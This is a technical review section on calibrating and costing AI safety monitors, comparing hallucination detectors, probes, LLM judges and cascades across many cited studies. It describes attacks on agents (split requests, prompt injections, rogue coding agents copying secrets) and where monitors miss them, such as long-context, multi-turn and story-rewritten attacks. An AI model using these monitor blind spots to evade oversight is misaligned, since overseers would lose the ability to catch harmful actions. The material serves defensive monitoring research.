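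Separate thresholds require more data, since each group needs its own minimum sample. For a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, six groups need at least 1,794 normal units in total, compared with 299 for a single threshold. Some groups will be too small for a separate threshold. In Gao's hijacking test, the monitor based on visible information raised two false alarms at the 5% setting, both on tasks that used the workplace chat tool Slack. The false-alarm rate was 14.3% for those tasks and 2.7% overall. But only 14 of the safe test tasks used Slack, and a separate 5% threshold would have needed at least 59 safe Slack tasks for calibration alone.

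## How much detection heavyweight scores buy, and at what cost

Calibration sets the same limit on false alarms for lightweight and heavyweight scores, so an operator pays for a heavyweight score only to catch more anomalies or catch them sooner. The cost is easier to estimate than the benefit because it depends mostly on the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

### Tokens read and written

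Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for the cost of checking one conversation with a verifier. In simplified notation, it is

cost = κ_in × R + κ_out × N × W

Here R is the total number of tokens the verifier reads across all its checks, and W is the total it writes if it gives one rating per check. N is the number of ratings it averages at each check, and κ_in and κ_out are the prices per token read and written. The N ratings at each check can share one reading, so N does not multiply R.

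Suppose a conversation has 20 messages of 200 tokens each. The verifier checks every message and writes a 100-token explanation with each rating. Writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. The last column gives the total cost as a multiple of the cost of reading one token.

| What the verifier reads at each check | Ratings per check | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
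| Latest message | 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Whole conversation so far | 1 | 42,000 | 2,000 | 52,000 |
| Latest message | 5 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 54,000 |
| Whole conversation so far | 5 | 42,000 | 10,000 | 92,000 |

Doubling a conversation from 20 to 40 messages doubles the tokens read by a verifier that reads only the latest message, but almost quadruples them, to 164,000, for one that rereads everything. Storing the computations for earlier messages avoids much of the repeated computation. Explanations can require even more computation, since Pramod and colleagues estimate that step-by-step reasoning multiplies the tokens written by 10 to 100.

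The same formula covers resampling. Suppose the shop's AI assistant reads a 500-token prompt and writes a 200-token answer. Sampling ten more answers costs 500 + 5 × 2,000 = 10,500 units. A verifier with the same prices that reads the prompt and answer and writes a one-token verdict costs 500 + 200 + 5 = 705 units. Both scores are heavyweight, but resampling costs about 15 times as much as the verifier, which could also be a smaller, cheaper model.

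### Delay

Running the ten samples in parallel shortens the wait. If each answer takes four seconds, ten samples in sequence add 40 seconds. In parallel they add about four, or slightly more because the service has to wait for the slowest one. If they start at the same time as the customer's answer, the added delay may be less than a second, plus the time needed to compare them. The service still has to generate ten extra answers in every case, and at busy times those compete with other customers' requests for computing capacity.

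Delay matters most when the answer is held back until the check finishes, because every customer then waits, including the large majority whose answers are normal. A check that runs afterwards adds no delay and can be run when demand is low, but by then the customer may have acted on the invented delivery date. For software agents the damage may be permanent, as Pramod and colleagues point out, because nobody can take back stolen data. An operator could compromise by holding back only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and emails, and checking the rest later.

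### A reward model against free log-probabilities

Few studies compare a lightweight and a heavyweight score at the same calibrated false-alarm rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does so for step-by-step maths solutions written by Mistral-7B-Instruct. The heavyweight score came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reward model that rates each step. The lightweight score was the lowest token log-probability in each step, which Mistral produces anyway as it writes.

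With both scores, the alarm sounded at the first step rated below a fixed threshold, and calibration limited the share of correct solutions that raised an alarm at any step. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, the reward model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions and the log-probabilities caught about half. The gap appeared with all four calibration methods in the study. Schirmer and colleagues also tried scores based on the whole distribution over possible tokens, but these did no better than the log-probabilities.

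These numbers allow a rough estimate of what each extra catch costs. If π is the share of outputs that are anomalous, and d_heavy and d_light are the two detection rates, then

heavyweight checks per extra anomaly caught = 1 / (π × (d_heavy − d_light))

With detection rates of 90% and 50%, a service where 1% of solutions are wrong would run the reward model 250 times for each additional error it caught. If only 0.1% were wrong, it would need 2,500 runs per additional error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected error does.

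The estimate is optimistic, because few operators could accept false alarms on 30% of correct outputs. Mistral-7B-Instruct is also an old, weak model that solved only 26% of the problems, and the reward model was trained specifically for mathematics. A stronger model's mistakes might be harder for a 7-billion-parameter verifier to spot.

The fit between verifier and task also seemed to matter in two tests on harmful outputs. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier caught nearly all harmful answers. It had been fine-tuned on FineHarm's own training data to judge harm token by token. On conversations where people had tried to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful replies, the detection rate stayed below 80% with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, as the verifier. The two collections also differ in difficulty, so the results don't show how much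 the fine-tuning contributed.

### One threshold or a sequential test

The rule that turns a verifier's ratings into an alarm can itself be simple or elaborate. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, combine all the ratings so far into a running measure of evidence:

M_t = probability density of the first t ratings among failed solutions / their density among successful ones

The alarm sounds when M_t reaches 1/α. If a solution is successful, M_t has an expected value of 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The operator can therefore check after every step, for solutions of any length, without pushing the false-alarm rate above α.

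The true densities are unknown, so the method trains a classifier for each step to estimate f_t, the probability that the solution will succeed given its ratings so far. If π_1 is the share of solutions that succeed, the estimate of M_t is

(1 − f_t) / f_t × π_1 / (1 − π_1)

Suppose 90% of solutions succeed and f_t has dropped to 0.3. The estimate is 2.33 × 9 = 21, which exceeds 20, so an alarm with α = 0.05 sounds.

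Ville's inequality applies to the true ratio but not necessarily to an estimate of it. A second version of the method therefore computes the estimate on held-out successful solutions and sets the threshold from the highest value each one reaches. This limits false alarms with a chosen confidence. *E-valuator* also suggests recovering an exact guarantee by assuming that ratings at different steps are independent and identically distributed.

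Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of the sequential test with a single threshold on the raw ratings, calibrated to meet the false-alarm target either on average or with high confidence. The maths solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and from Mistral. The first version of the test caught the most errors at low false-alarm targets, but on Mistral's solutions it exceeded the 5% and 10% targets. Mistral's low success rate (π_1 = 0.26) may have contributed, because an alarm at α = 0.05 then requires f_t to fall to about 1.7%, and classifiers often estimate such small probabilities poorly.

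The second version met its targets and caught about as many errors as the single threshold calibrated with confidence. It caught more harmful outputs than the other methods in the conversations with people, but the single thresholds caught the most in FineHarm.

The single threshold was faster in all the tests. On the maths problems, it typically raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, while the sequential tests took much longer. The comparison is imperfect because each method's average delay covers only the errors it caught, so a method that catches extra, subtler errors late will look slower. Even so, an operator with a good verifier has little reason to start with the sequential test, which needs a classifier for every step and enough long solutions to train the later classifiers.

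### Many detectors under one protocol

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia, exam questions, summaries, maths, code and tool calls. Every detector scored the same answers, written by four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and labelled by GPT-4o-mini. The study did not use conformal calibration.

Its main comparison groups the detectors by the access they need. Across the four models, detectors that see only text had average AUROCs of 0.61–0.68. The averages were 0.65–0.68 for detectors that use token probabilities and 0.65–0.69 for those that use activations or other internal signals. Each group mixes cheap and expensive scores, so the differences between groups say little about what extra computation buys. Sorting individual scores by the number of extra answers they need is more informative:

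| Score | Extra answers | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SAPLMA (probe trained on labelled answers) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND (another activation-based classifier) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Model judges its own answer | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, comparing embeddings | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
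| EigenScore | 5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On three of the four models, perplexity had a higher average AUROC than any score that resampled answers. The closest result was on Qwen3-8B, where length-normalised entropy, a resampling score, was within 0.001 of perplexity. However, the two scores have identical AUROCs on 13 of that model's 17 datasets, which suggests a recording error. A smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, with seven datasets, gave the same order, with MIND averaging 0.80, perplexity 0.72 and the best resampling score 0.67.

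Resampling helped more with maths and code. For Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.67 on maths, compared with 0.77 for a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model. On code, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.54 and EigenScore had 0.77. However, one of the two code datasets had only 33 test answers, and the 95% confidence interval for perplexity on that dataset was 0.30 to 0.77. On tool calls, the two activation-based classifiers had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, while no resampling score exceeded 0.79.

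Semantic entropy did much worse here than in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, where it averaged 0.790. Li, Fang and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and included tasks such as multiple-choice questions and code, for which grouping answers by meaning may work less well. They also adapted the detectors to fit the common protocol, which may partly explain the low figures.

The benchmark also makes weak scores look better than they are by using the test labels to choose each score's direction, so no AUROC in the main results is below 0.50. An operator without labelled failures couldn't do this.

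Li, Fang and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. The times include preparing the data each score needs and training the probe.

| Score | Extra answers per question | Extra tokens per question | Time for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 s |
| SAPLMA probe | 0 | 0 | 4.6 s |
| Model states its confidence | 1 | 3 | 10.9 s |
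| Model judges its own answer | 1 | 68 | 173.9 s |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 224 | 435.3 s |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 443.8 s |

Generating the extra answers takes nearly all the time for the last two scores. Comparing the answers by meaning instead of by word overlap adds less than nine seconds per 100 questions, so an operator who already samples answers would save little time with the simpler comparison. Sampling took about 4.4 seconds per question, at roughly 50 tokens a second, which suggests that the benchmark generated the answers one after another. A live service could generate them in parallel and finish much sooner.

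Two other entries in the timing results are easy to misread. SAR, a resampling score, is listed at 5.1 seconds even though it uses the same five extra answers, so that figure apparently excludes the time to generate them. A probe that approximates semantic entropy is listed at 452.9 seconds, but it needs the extra answers only for training and then takes less than a millisecond per answer.

The timing runs also trained the SAPLMA probe on only about 60 examples per dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.58, down from 0.72 on the same four datasets in the full benchmark. The small test sets make both the drop and the exact figures uncertain. Still, an operator with only a few dozen labelled answers shouldn't expect to match the results in the main comparison.

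### Getting more from a single run

Some of the advantage of heavyweight scores disappears when a lightweight score makes better use of the original run. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine an answer's mean token entropy with its highest one. They pool the token entropies from many reference answers and define F(z) as the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most z. The Calibrated Entropy Score is

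CES = √(F(mean entropy) × F(highest entropy))

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than the entropy of 80% of reference tokens, and its highest entropy is higher than that of 99.5%, the score is √(0.80 × 0.995), or 0.89. Because both quantities are on the same scale, one very uncertain token can raise the score but can't determine it alone.

The study compared this score with 16 others on ten models and eight sets of questions. Its average rank was 6.29, while the best method's was 6.16, and gaps of less than 2.8 were not statistically significant. Several methods that need repeated runs were therefore statistically indistinguishable from a score that needs one. The results for two of the models, averaged over the eight question sets, show how small the differences between scores can be:

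| Score | Runs needed | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | One | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | One | 0.665 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Kernel language entropy, a relative of semantic entropy | Several | 0.675 | 0.640 |

The new score barely improves on perplexity. It matches the resampling methods mostly because perplexity already nearly matches them on short answers to questions. Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers per test to build the reference distribution and to measure AUROC, so the AUROC figures may be slightly too high. They expect the score to lose power on answers of fewer than ten tokens and did not test long answers.

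The theoretical limit on false alarms assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent, which is only roughly true of text. An operator can avoid this assumption by building F from one set of answers and computing conformal p-values from another. F can be built without labels, since a version built from all answers did at least as well as one built from only correct answers.

A different approach reuses a part of the system that many services already run. In speculative decoding, a small draft module guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which speeds up writing. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, turn the draft module into a monitor:

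1. Let the main model and the draft module process the text as usual, and keep the draft module's stored results.
2. Add a learned vector at the end of the text, in place of the next token, and run the draft module for one more step.
3. Multiply the module's output by learned weights and add up the products to get the score.
4. Discard the extra step, so that it does not affect the text the service is writing.

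The method can also repeat step 2 with up to five learned vectors. Training adjusts only these vectors and the weights, which total fewer than 20,000 numbers in most versions. Each extra monitor adds less than 1% to the compute. The draft module can read the whole text, unlike a probe that reads only the last token's activations.

The table shows accuracy on four tasks for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4-mini served as a prompted judge and had no training for the tasks.

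| Task | Last-token probe | Probe with maximum pooling | Draft module, one vector | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the system's instructions | 81.7% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Reasoning repeats itself | 88.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 74.5% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 53.0% |
| Unsafe request | 75.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 78.1% |

On unsafe requests, two dedicated 8-billion-parameter safety classifiers reached 74.5% and 67.3%. The lightweight monitor therefore matched or beat verifiers that must reread the whole request. However, the comparison was uneven because the draft module was trained on thousands of labelled examples for each task, while the judge had only a prompt. For the two reasoning tasks, the labels came from GPT-5.4, so a monitor trained on them could learn that model's particular way of judging.

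The draft module saves too little computation over maximum pooling to matter. On this model, the maximum-pooling probe needs about 360,000 multiplications per token, roughly 0.001% of the model's own computation. The draft module's main advantage may be that it is more accurate on unfamiliar data. When Zhang and colleagues trained monitors for Qwen3.5-9B on one collection of unsafe requests and tested them on another, the draft module with two vectors kept an accuracy of 79%, while both probes fell to 69%.

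That was only one transfer test. The reasoning tasks had 200 test examples each, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about five points. The method also depends on a good draft module. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose draft module was trained separately and much more briefly, the method did worse than the last-token probe at recognising reasoning with several hypotheses.

### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

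OpenHalDet and Villani and colleagues rank scores mainly by AUROC, and Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on balanced data. Neither measure gives the detection rate at a strict threshold. On the small models that Cherif tested, three of the six detectors scored correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A ranking from such models may not hold for a current commercial model. Resampling may be less useful with a stronger model, but that model may be better at judging its own answers.

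Pramod and colleagues used newer models and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. Their benchmark has about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work, with two types of attack. In a split request, the user divides a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. In a prompt injection, a harmful instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email. The researchers prompted the verifier, Gemma 4 26B, to rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and averaged five ratings for each score. They set the thresholds using the test data instead of conformal calibration.

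| What the verifier reads and judges | Split requests: AUROC | Split requests: detection | Injections: AUROC | Injections: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; judges the agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| User and tool messages plus latest action; judges the action | 0.911 | 94% | 0.852 | 73% |
| Whole history; judges the latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes from the history, chosen in a separate call | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |
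| Whole history; judges the combined intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |

AUROC can be misleading. On split requests, the verifiers in the first two rows differ by only 0.007 in AUROC, but one catches 78% of attacks and the other 94%.

When the verifier judged the agent's latest action, reading the whole history was worth the extra computation, raising detection by 16 points on split requests and 18 on injections. The separate call to select quotes did not improve detection further. The wording of the prompt mattered more here than the amount of computation. The last verifier read just as much history but judged what the tasks were for, and on injections it was close to guessing. Even at its strictest threshold, it flagged 63% of harmless transcripts.

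The extra call did improve timing slightly. Pramod and colleagues also counted how often the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. For split requests, this happened in 50% of attacks with the quote-based verifier, 43% with the one that judged the latest action given the whole history, and 17% with the one that judged combined intent. Almost all the mistimed alarms were early, often during harmless preparatory steps. Choosing the thresholds on separate data lowered these figures by about 12 points on average, so they are also too high.

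A smaller verifier also saves money, but how well it works depends on the attack. In tests with Qwen3.5 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, verifiers that read the whole history kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on ordinary split requests at every size. On injections, the AUROC of the verifier that judged the latest action fell from 0.98 with the largest model to 0.81 with the smallest.

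## A lightweight score first, a heavyweight one where needed

Another way to save money is to keep the large verifier and run it on fewer outputs. In a cascade, the service computes a lightweight score for every output and uses it to choose which ones to escalate to a heavyweight score. If the service holds answers until the checks finish, only customers with escalated answers notice a delay.

### What a cascade costs and catches

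The mean cost per output is

mean cost = lightweight cost + share escalated × heavyweight cost

The heavyweight cost here is the average over escalated outputs, which may differ from the average over all outputs. For example, if suspicious conversations tend to be long, checking the 5% that are escalated will cost more than 5% of what checking all of them would.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 0.1% are anomalous. The cascade escalates 5% of the normal outputs and 70% of the anomalous ones. The heavyweight score then flags 2% of the escalated normal outputs and 90% of the escalated anomalies.

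| Arrangement | Heavyweight runs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight score alone | 0 | 700 | 49,950 | 1.4% |
| Heavyweight score on everything | 1,000,000 | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| Cascade | 50,650 | 630 | 999 | 38.7% |

The cascade needs about a twentieth of the heavyweight runs and raises a twentieth of the false alarms, but it misses 270 anomalies that the heavyweight score would have caught. This comparison favors the cascade, because an operator who ran the heavyweight score on everything could also raise its threshold until it gave only 999 false alarms. It would then catch fewer than 900 anomalies, which may or may not be more than the cascade's 630. The cascade certainly saves computation, but whether it is also more accurate depends on the scores.

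If both scores must flag an output to raise an alarm, the cascade can't detect anomalies that the lightweight score doesn't escalate. In the example, even a perfect heavyweight score would catch only 700 of the 1,000 anomalies. To raise this limit, the operator has to escalate more outputs. If escalating 90% of the anomalies also meant escalating 20% of the normal outputs, the number of heavyweight runs would rise to 200,700.

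The example also assumes that the heavyweight score has the same error rates on escalated outputs as on others. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security holes, states that if two stages make independent errors, the cascade's detection rate is the product of the stages' detection rates, and its false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates. Real errors often overlap. For example, a harmless question about killing a Python process may trigger both a probe and a verifier. If the heavyweight score flagged 20% of the escalated normal outputs, the cascade would raise 9,990 false alarms instead of 999. The heavyweight score's overall false-alarm rate could still be 2% if it flagged only about 1% of the normal outputs that the cascade did not escalate.

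Overlap between the two scores can also help, because if the lightweight score escalates mainly blatant anomalies, the heavyweight score may catch more than 90% of them. But a second stage that only repeats the first stage's mistakes adds nothing. *Agentic Security* therefore recommends stages that differ meaningfully, such as by using a model from another provider or another kind of evidence. It warns that two prompts to the same model are in effect one detector with extra delay.

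A probe followed by a separate verifier seems to meet this requirement fairly well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On attempted attacks, the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned classifier were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

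### Calibrating the cascade as one score

The operator can avoid any assumption about overlapping errors by treating the cascade as a single non-conformity score. If the lightweight score is too low for escalation, the cascade score is 0. Otherwise it is the heavyweight score, on a scale where every value is above 0. The operator fixes the escalation threshold first, then scores a calibration set with the cascade and sets the alarm threshold as usual.

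With 199 normal answers and 5% escalation, calibration needs only about ten heavyweight scores, and the other answers tie at 0. For α = 0.02, the alarm threshold is again the fourth-highest score, and the usual 2% bound holds.

Another approach is to run the heavyweight score on 199 ordinary normal answers and use the fourth-highest value as the second-stage threshold. The 2% bound then applies to normal answers in general, but not to the escalated ones, which were selected for looking unusual on the lightweight score. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same problem in conformal prediction, where a guarantee that holds on average can fail for cases selected by some criterion. They address it by computing the threshold only from calibration examples that pass the same selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops such guarantees for cases selected by a data-dependent rule.

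The consequences depend on how the cascade raises alarms. If both stages must agree, at most 2% of all normal answers still raise an alarm, because each alarm needs a heavyweight score above its threshold. But the operator can't rely on the much lower rate of 0.1% that multiplying 5% by 2% would suggest. If either stage can raise an alarm alone, the rates can add up. For example, a lightweight score that directly flags 1% of normal answers and a heavyweight score that flags another 2% together flag 3%.

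To flag at most 2% of escalated normal answers, the operator needs at least 49 of them for calibration. If the lightweight score escalates 5% of normal answers, the operator must collect about 980 normal answers to get 49 escalated ones.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) shows how much valid thresholds matter. It tested five cascades of language-model judges, in which each judge either accepted its own verdict or passed the case to the next. The cascades were meant to meet an error target in at least 90% of runs. They met it in 91–95% of runs when every stage had a valid guarantee, but in only 64–76% with a simpler calibration that lacked this guarantee, and adding more models didn't fix the shortfall.

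### Which outputs to escalate

The simplest rule is to escalate every output with a high lightweight score and release the rest. The heavyweight score then mainly clears false alarms. A second option is to release outputs with low lightweight scores, raise an alarm at once for those with very high scores, and run the heavyweight score only on the uncertain cases in between. A third is to escalate the outputs for which the cascade predicts a heavyweight run would improve the verdict.

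Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, proved that two thresholds are optimal under certain conditions. Their argument compares the expected costs of three actions. Let p be the probability, judging by the lightweight score, that an output is anomalous. If a heavyweight run costs 1, a missed anomaly costs m and a false alarm costs f, then

- releasing the output costs p × m on average,
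- raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × f on average,
- running the heavyweight score costs 1, assuming that its verdict is always right.

Suppose a missed anomaly costs as much as 500 heavyweight runs and a false alarm costs as much as 20. Escalating is then cheapest when p is between 0.2% and 95%. If anomalies are rare, very few outputs will have p above 95%, so the uncertain-score rule will escalate almost the same outputs as the high-score rule. The two rules differ more in tests where half the examples are anomalous.

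The proof requires the probabilities to be accurate, so that 10% of the outputs with p = 0.1 are anomalous. They must also be informative. A score that gave every output a probability of 0.1% could be accurate, but the expected cost of releasing each output would be 0.5, and the cascade would never escalate anything.

Both rules ignore whether the heavyweight score would do any better on the case in question. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows why this matters for cascades that replace a cheap model's answer with an expensive model's answer. Compared with escalating the same share of questions at random, and averaged over all possible shares, escalating the cheap model's least confident answers improves accuracy by

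gain = a(1 − a)(A₁ − 0.5) − b(1 − b)(A₂ − 0.5)

Here a and b are the shares of questions that the cheap and expensive models answer correctly. A₁ is the AUROC of the confidence score for telling the cheap model's right answers from its wrong ones, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for the expensive model's answers.

Suppose the cheap model is right 70% of the time and the expensive one 85%. If A₁ is 0.75 and A₂ is 0.60, the gain is 4.0 percentage points. If A₂ is 0.80 instead, the gain falls to 1.4 points, even though the score detects the cheap model's errors just as well. A score with a high A₂ mostly measures how hard a question is, so it escalates many questions that the expensive model also gets wrong.

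Bouchard compared scores trained to predict whether the cheap model was right with scores trained to predict how much the next model would improve on it. When both used embeddings of the question and answer, training on the improvement raised the benefit of a two-model cascade by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of five benchmarks and made no difference on the fifth. When both used token probabilities instead, it added at most 0.6 points. A score based on mean token entropy, which needs no training, beat the embedding version on two of the five benchmarks.

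### Predicting when a heavyweight run will help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, applied the predicted-benefit rule to safety monitoring. Their cascade starts with a probe that estimates whether a conversation is high-stakes, and can replace the probe's estimate with that of a larger model, the expert. For a labelled example, they define

delegation value = probability the expert gives the correct label − probability the probe gives it

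One example is a report on an MRI scan of a wrist. The probe correctly rated it low-stakes, while the expert was almost certain that it was high-stakes, so the delegation value was −0.95. In another example, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confident that this was low-stakes, but the expert correctly rated it high-stakes, so the value was +1.00. A rule based on the probe's uncertainty escalated the wrist report but not the car question.

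The true label is unknown in live use, so a second probe predicts the delegation value from the same activations. Training this probe requires labelled examples that the expert has also scored. The cascade escalates a conversation when the prediction exceeds a threshold.

Pona and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that takes conversations in batches and escalates a fixed share of them, choosing those closest to the median probe score. They used four datasets covering online harm, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogue and software tools. With a budget that allowed the expert to examine 35% of conversations, the results were:

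| Expert | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, much better than the probe | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, worse than the probe on average | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

The test with the weak expert shows the benefit of escalating less often than the budget allows. When the budget allowed sending 80% of conversations to the expert, the new method sent only about 35%, because further calls did not improve its results on held-out data. The earlier method had to use the whole budget. It also averaged the probe's and expert's scores, while the new method used the expert's score alone. When Pona and colleagues made both methods use the same rule for combining scores, the new one kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets.

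The delegation values were hard to predict, with a rank correlation between predicted and true values of only 0.33 for the strong expert. The datasets were also balanced between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, so the accuracy gains are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a service where one output in a thousand is anomalous. A 35% budget would be generous for such a service.

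### What the guarantees cover

Calibrate-Then-Delegate can guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that the share of escalated conversations stays within a budget. It tests candidate thresholds on held-out data, from the most cautious to the least, and stops at the first one that might break the budget. It then picks the passing threshold that performs best on separate data. In 500 random splits of the data, with a 30% budget and 90% confidence, the method exceeded the budget in 3.0% of them with the strong expert and 4.0% with the weak one.

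The other option is to guarantee a minimum accuracy. For a target of 80% accuracy with 90% confidence, the method fell short in 5.6% of the divisions. A simpler method, which accepted any threshold that reached 80% on the same held-out data, fell short in 43.6%. But the method with the guarantee found no acceptable threshold in 34% of the divisions, and when it did find one, it escalated 45% of conversations on average, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

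Neither guarantee limits false alarms. A cascade can stay within its budget and still flag too many normal outputs, and 80% accuracy is compatible with many false-alarm rates. To bound false alarms, an operator still has to calibrate the cascade's final score on normal outputs.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) instead limits failures among the cases that never reach the expensive model. A small classifier predicts whether the cheap model, Mixtral-8x7B, can answer each question. Sending a question to Mixtral counts as a failure only if Mixtral gets it wrong and the expensive model, GPT-4, would have got it right. On grade-school maths, with a limit of 30%, an ordinary threshold tuned on validation data gave a failure rate of 31.7%. The calibrated threshold kept the rate to 28.0%, but sent only 37% of questions to the cheap model instead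 of 60%.

This kind of guarantee is less useful when anomalies are rare, because the failure rate can be low even when the lightweight score misses many of them. In the example with a million outputs, the lightweight score misses 300 anomalies, or 30% of the total. The cascade releases them among 949,350 unescalated outputs, so its failure rate is only 0.03%.

Kiyani and colleagues' method adjusts both thresholds as heavyweight verdicts arrive. Without assuming exchangeability, it limits wrong releases and wrong alarms in the long run, up to a margin that depends on the amount of data. It must also send a small random share of the confident cases to the heavyweight check, because mistakes among them would otherwise go undetected.

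### How a weak first stage spoils a cascade

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for monitors that watch AI coding agents for rogue behaviour, such as copying secrets to an outside server. The paper includes a cascade that first compares each step of the agent's work with 847 text patterns. If the patterns give a confident verdict, safe or unsafe, the cascade accepts it. Otherwise GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial language model, judges the step.

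The cascade sent 25.8% of steps to the judge, which reduced the cost per 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08, a saving of 74.2%. The share of escalated steps barely changed, from 25.1% to 26.9%, as Felicia and colleagues varied the proportion of rogue runs from 1% to 20%. But in a test on 108 rogue and 108 harmless runs, the saving came with a large loss of accuracy:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detections within three steps of the agent going rogue |
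|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| Patterns, then judge | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |
| Judge on every step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |

The patterns could raise an alarm without a call to the judge, and many of their alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. If 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in the benchmark's larger test set, only about 13% of the cascade's alarms would be real, compared with 60% for the judge alone. Using the patterns only to escalate to the judge, and never to raise alarms, would remove most of these false alarms but require more calls to the judge.

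The size of the gap is uncertain. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the judge had a false-alarm rate of 36.4% and the cascade 25.8%, which reverses their order. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because the harmless runs in the larger one came from templates they had used to develop the patterns.

A first stage can also fail by giving anomalies a low score. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with the same model prompted to judge the requests.

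| Measure | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on long ordinary prompts | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
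| Weighted error | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The long prompts hid a request among whole code repositories and often ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. A linear probe that averaged its token scores did even worse than the attention probe on long attacks, missing 99.1%. Kramár and colleagues name false alarms on long inputs as the attention design's weakness, but that problem did not appear in this test. In a cascade, an attack with a very low probe score never reaches the judge, however good the judge is. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

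### Cascades in commercial services

Kramár and colleagues combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash under the uncertain-score rule. With the judge deciding about 8% of cases, the weighted error was lower than for either the probe or the judge alone. This measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so it isn't clear that the cascade was more accurate than the judge, but the results support the claim that it was about as accurate and far cheaper.

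The paper also reports a cascade that had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much. This result probably comes from a different setting, since judging 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as judging them all. Escalating more prompts than in the best setting increased the error.

The study scored users' requests, not the model's outputs, and did not use conformal calibration. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

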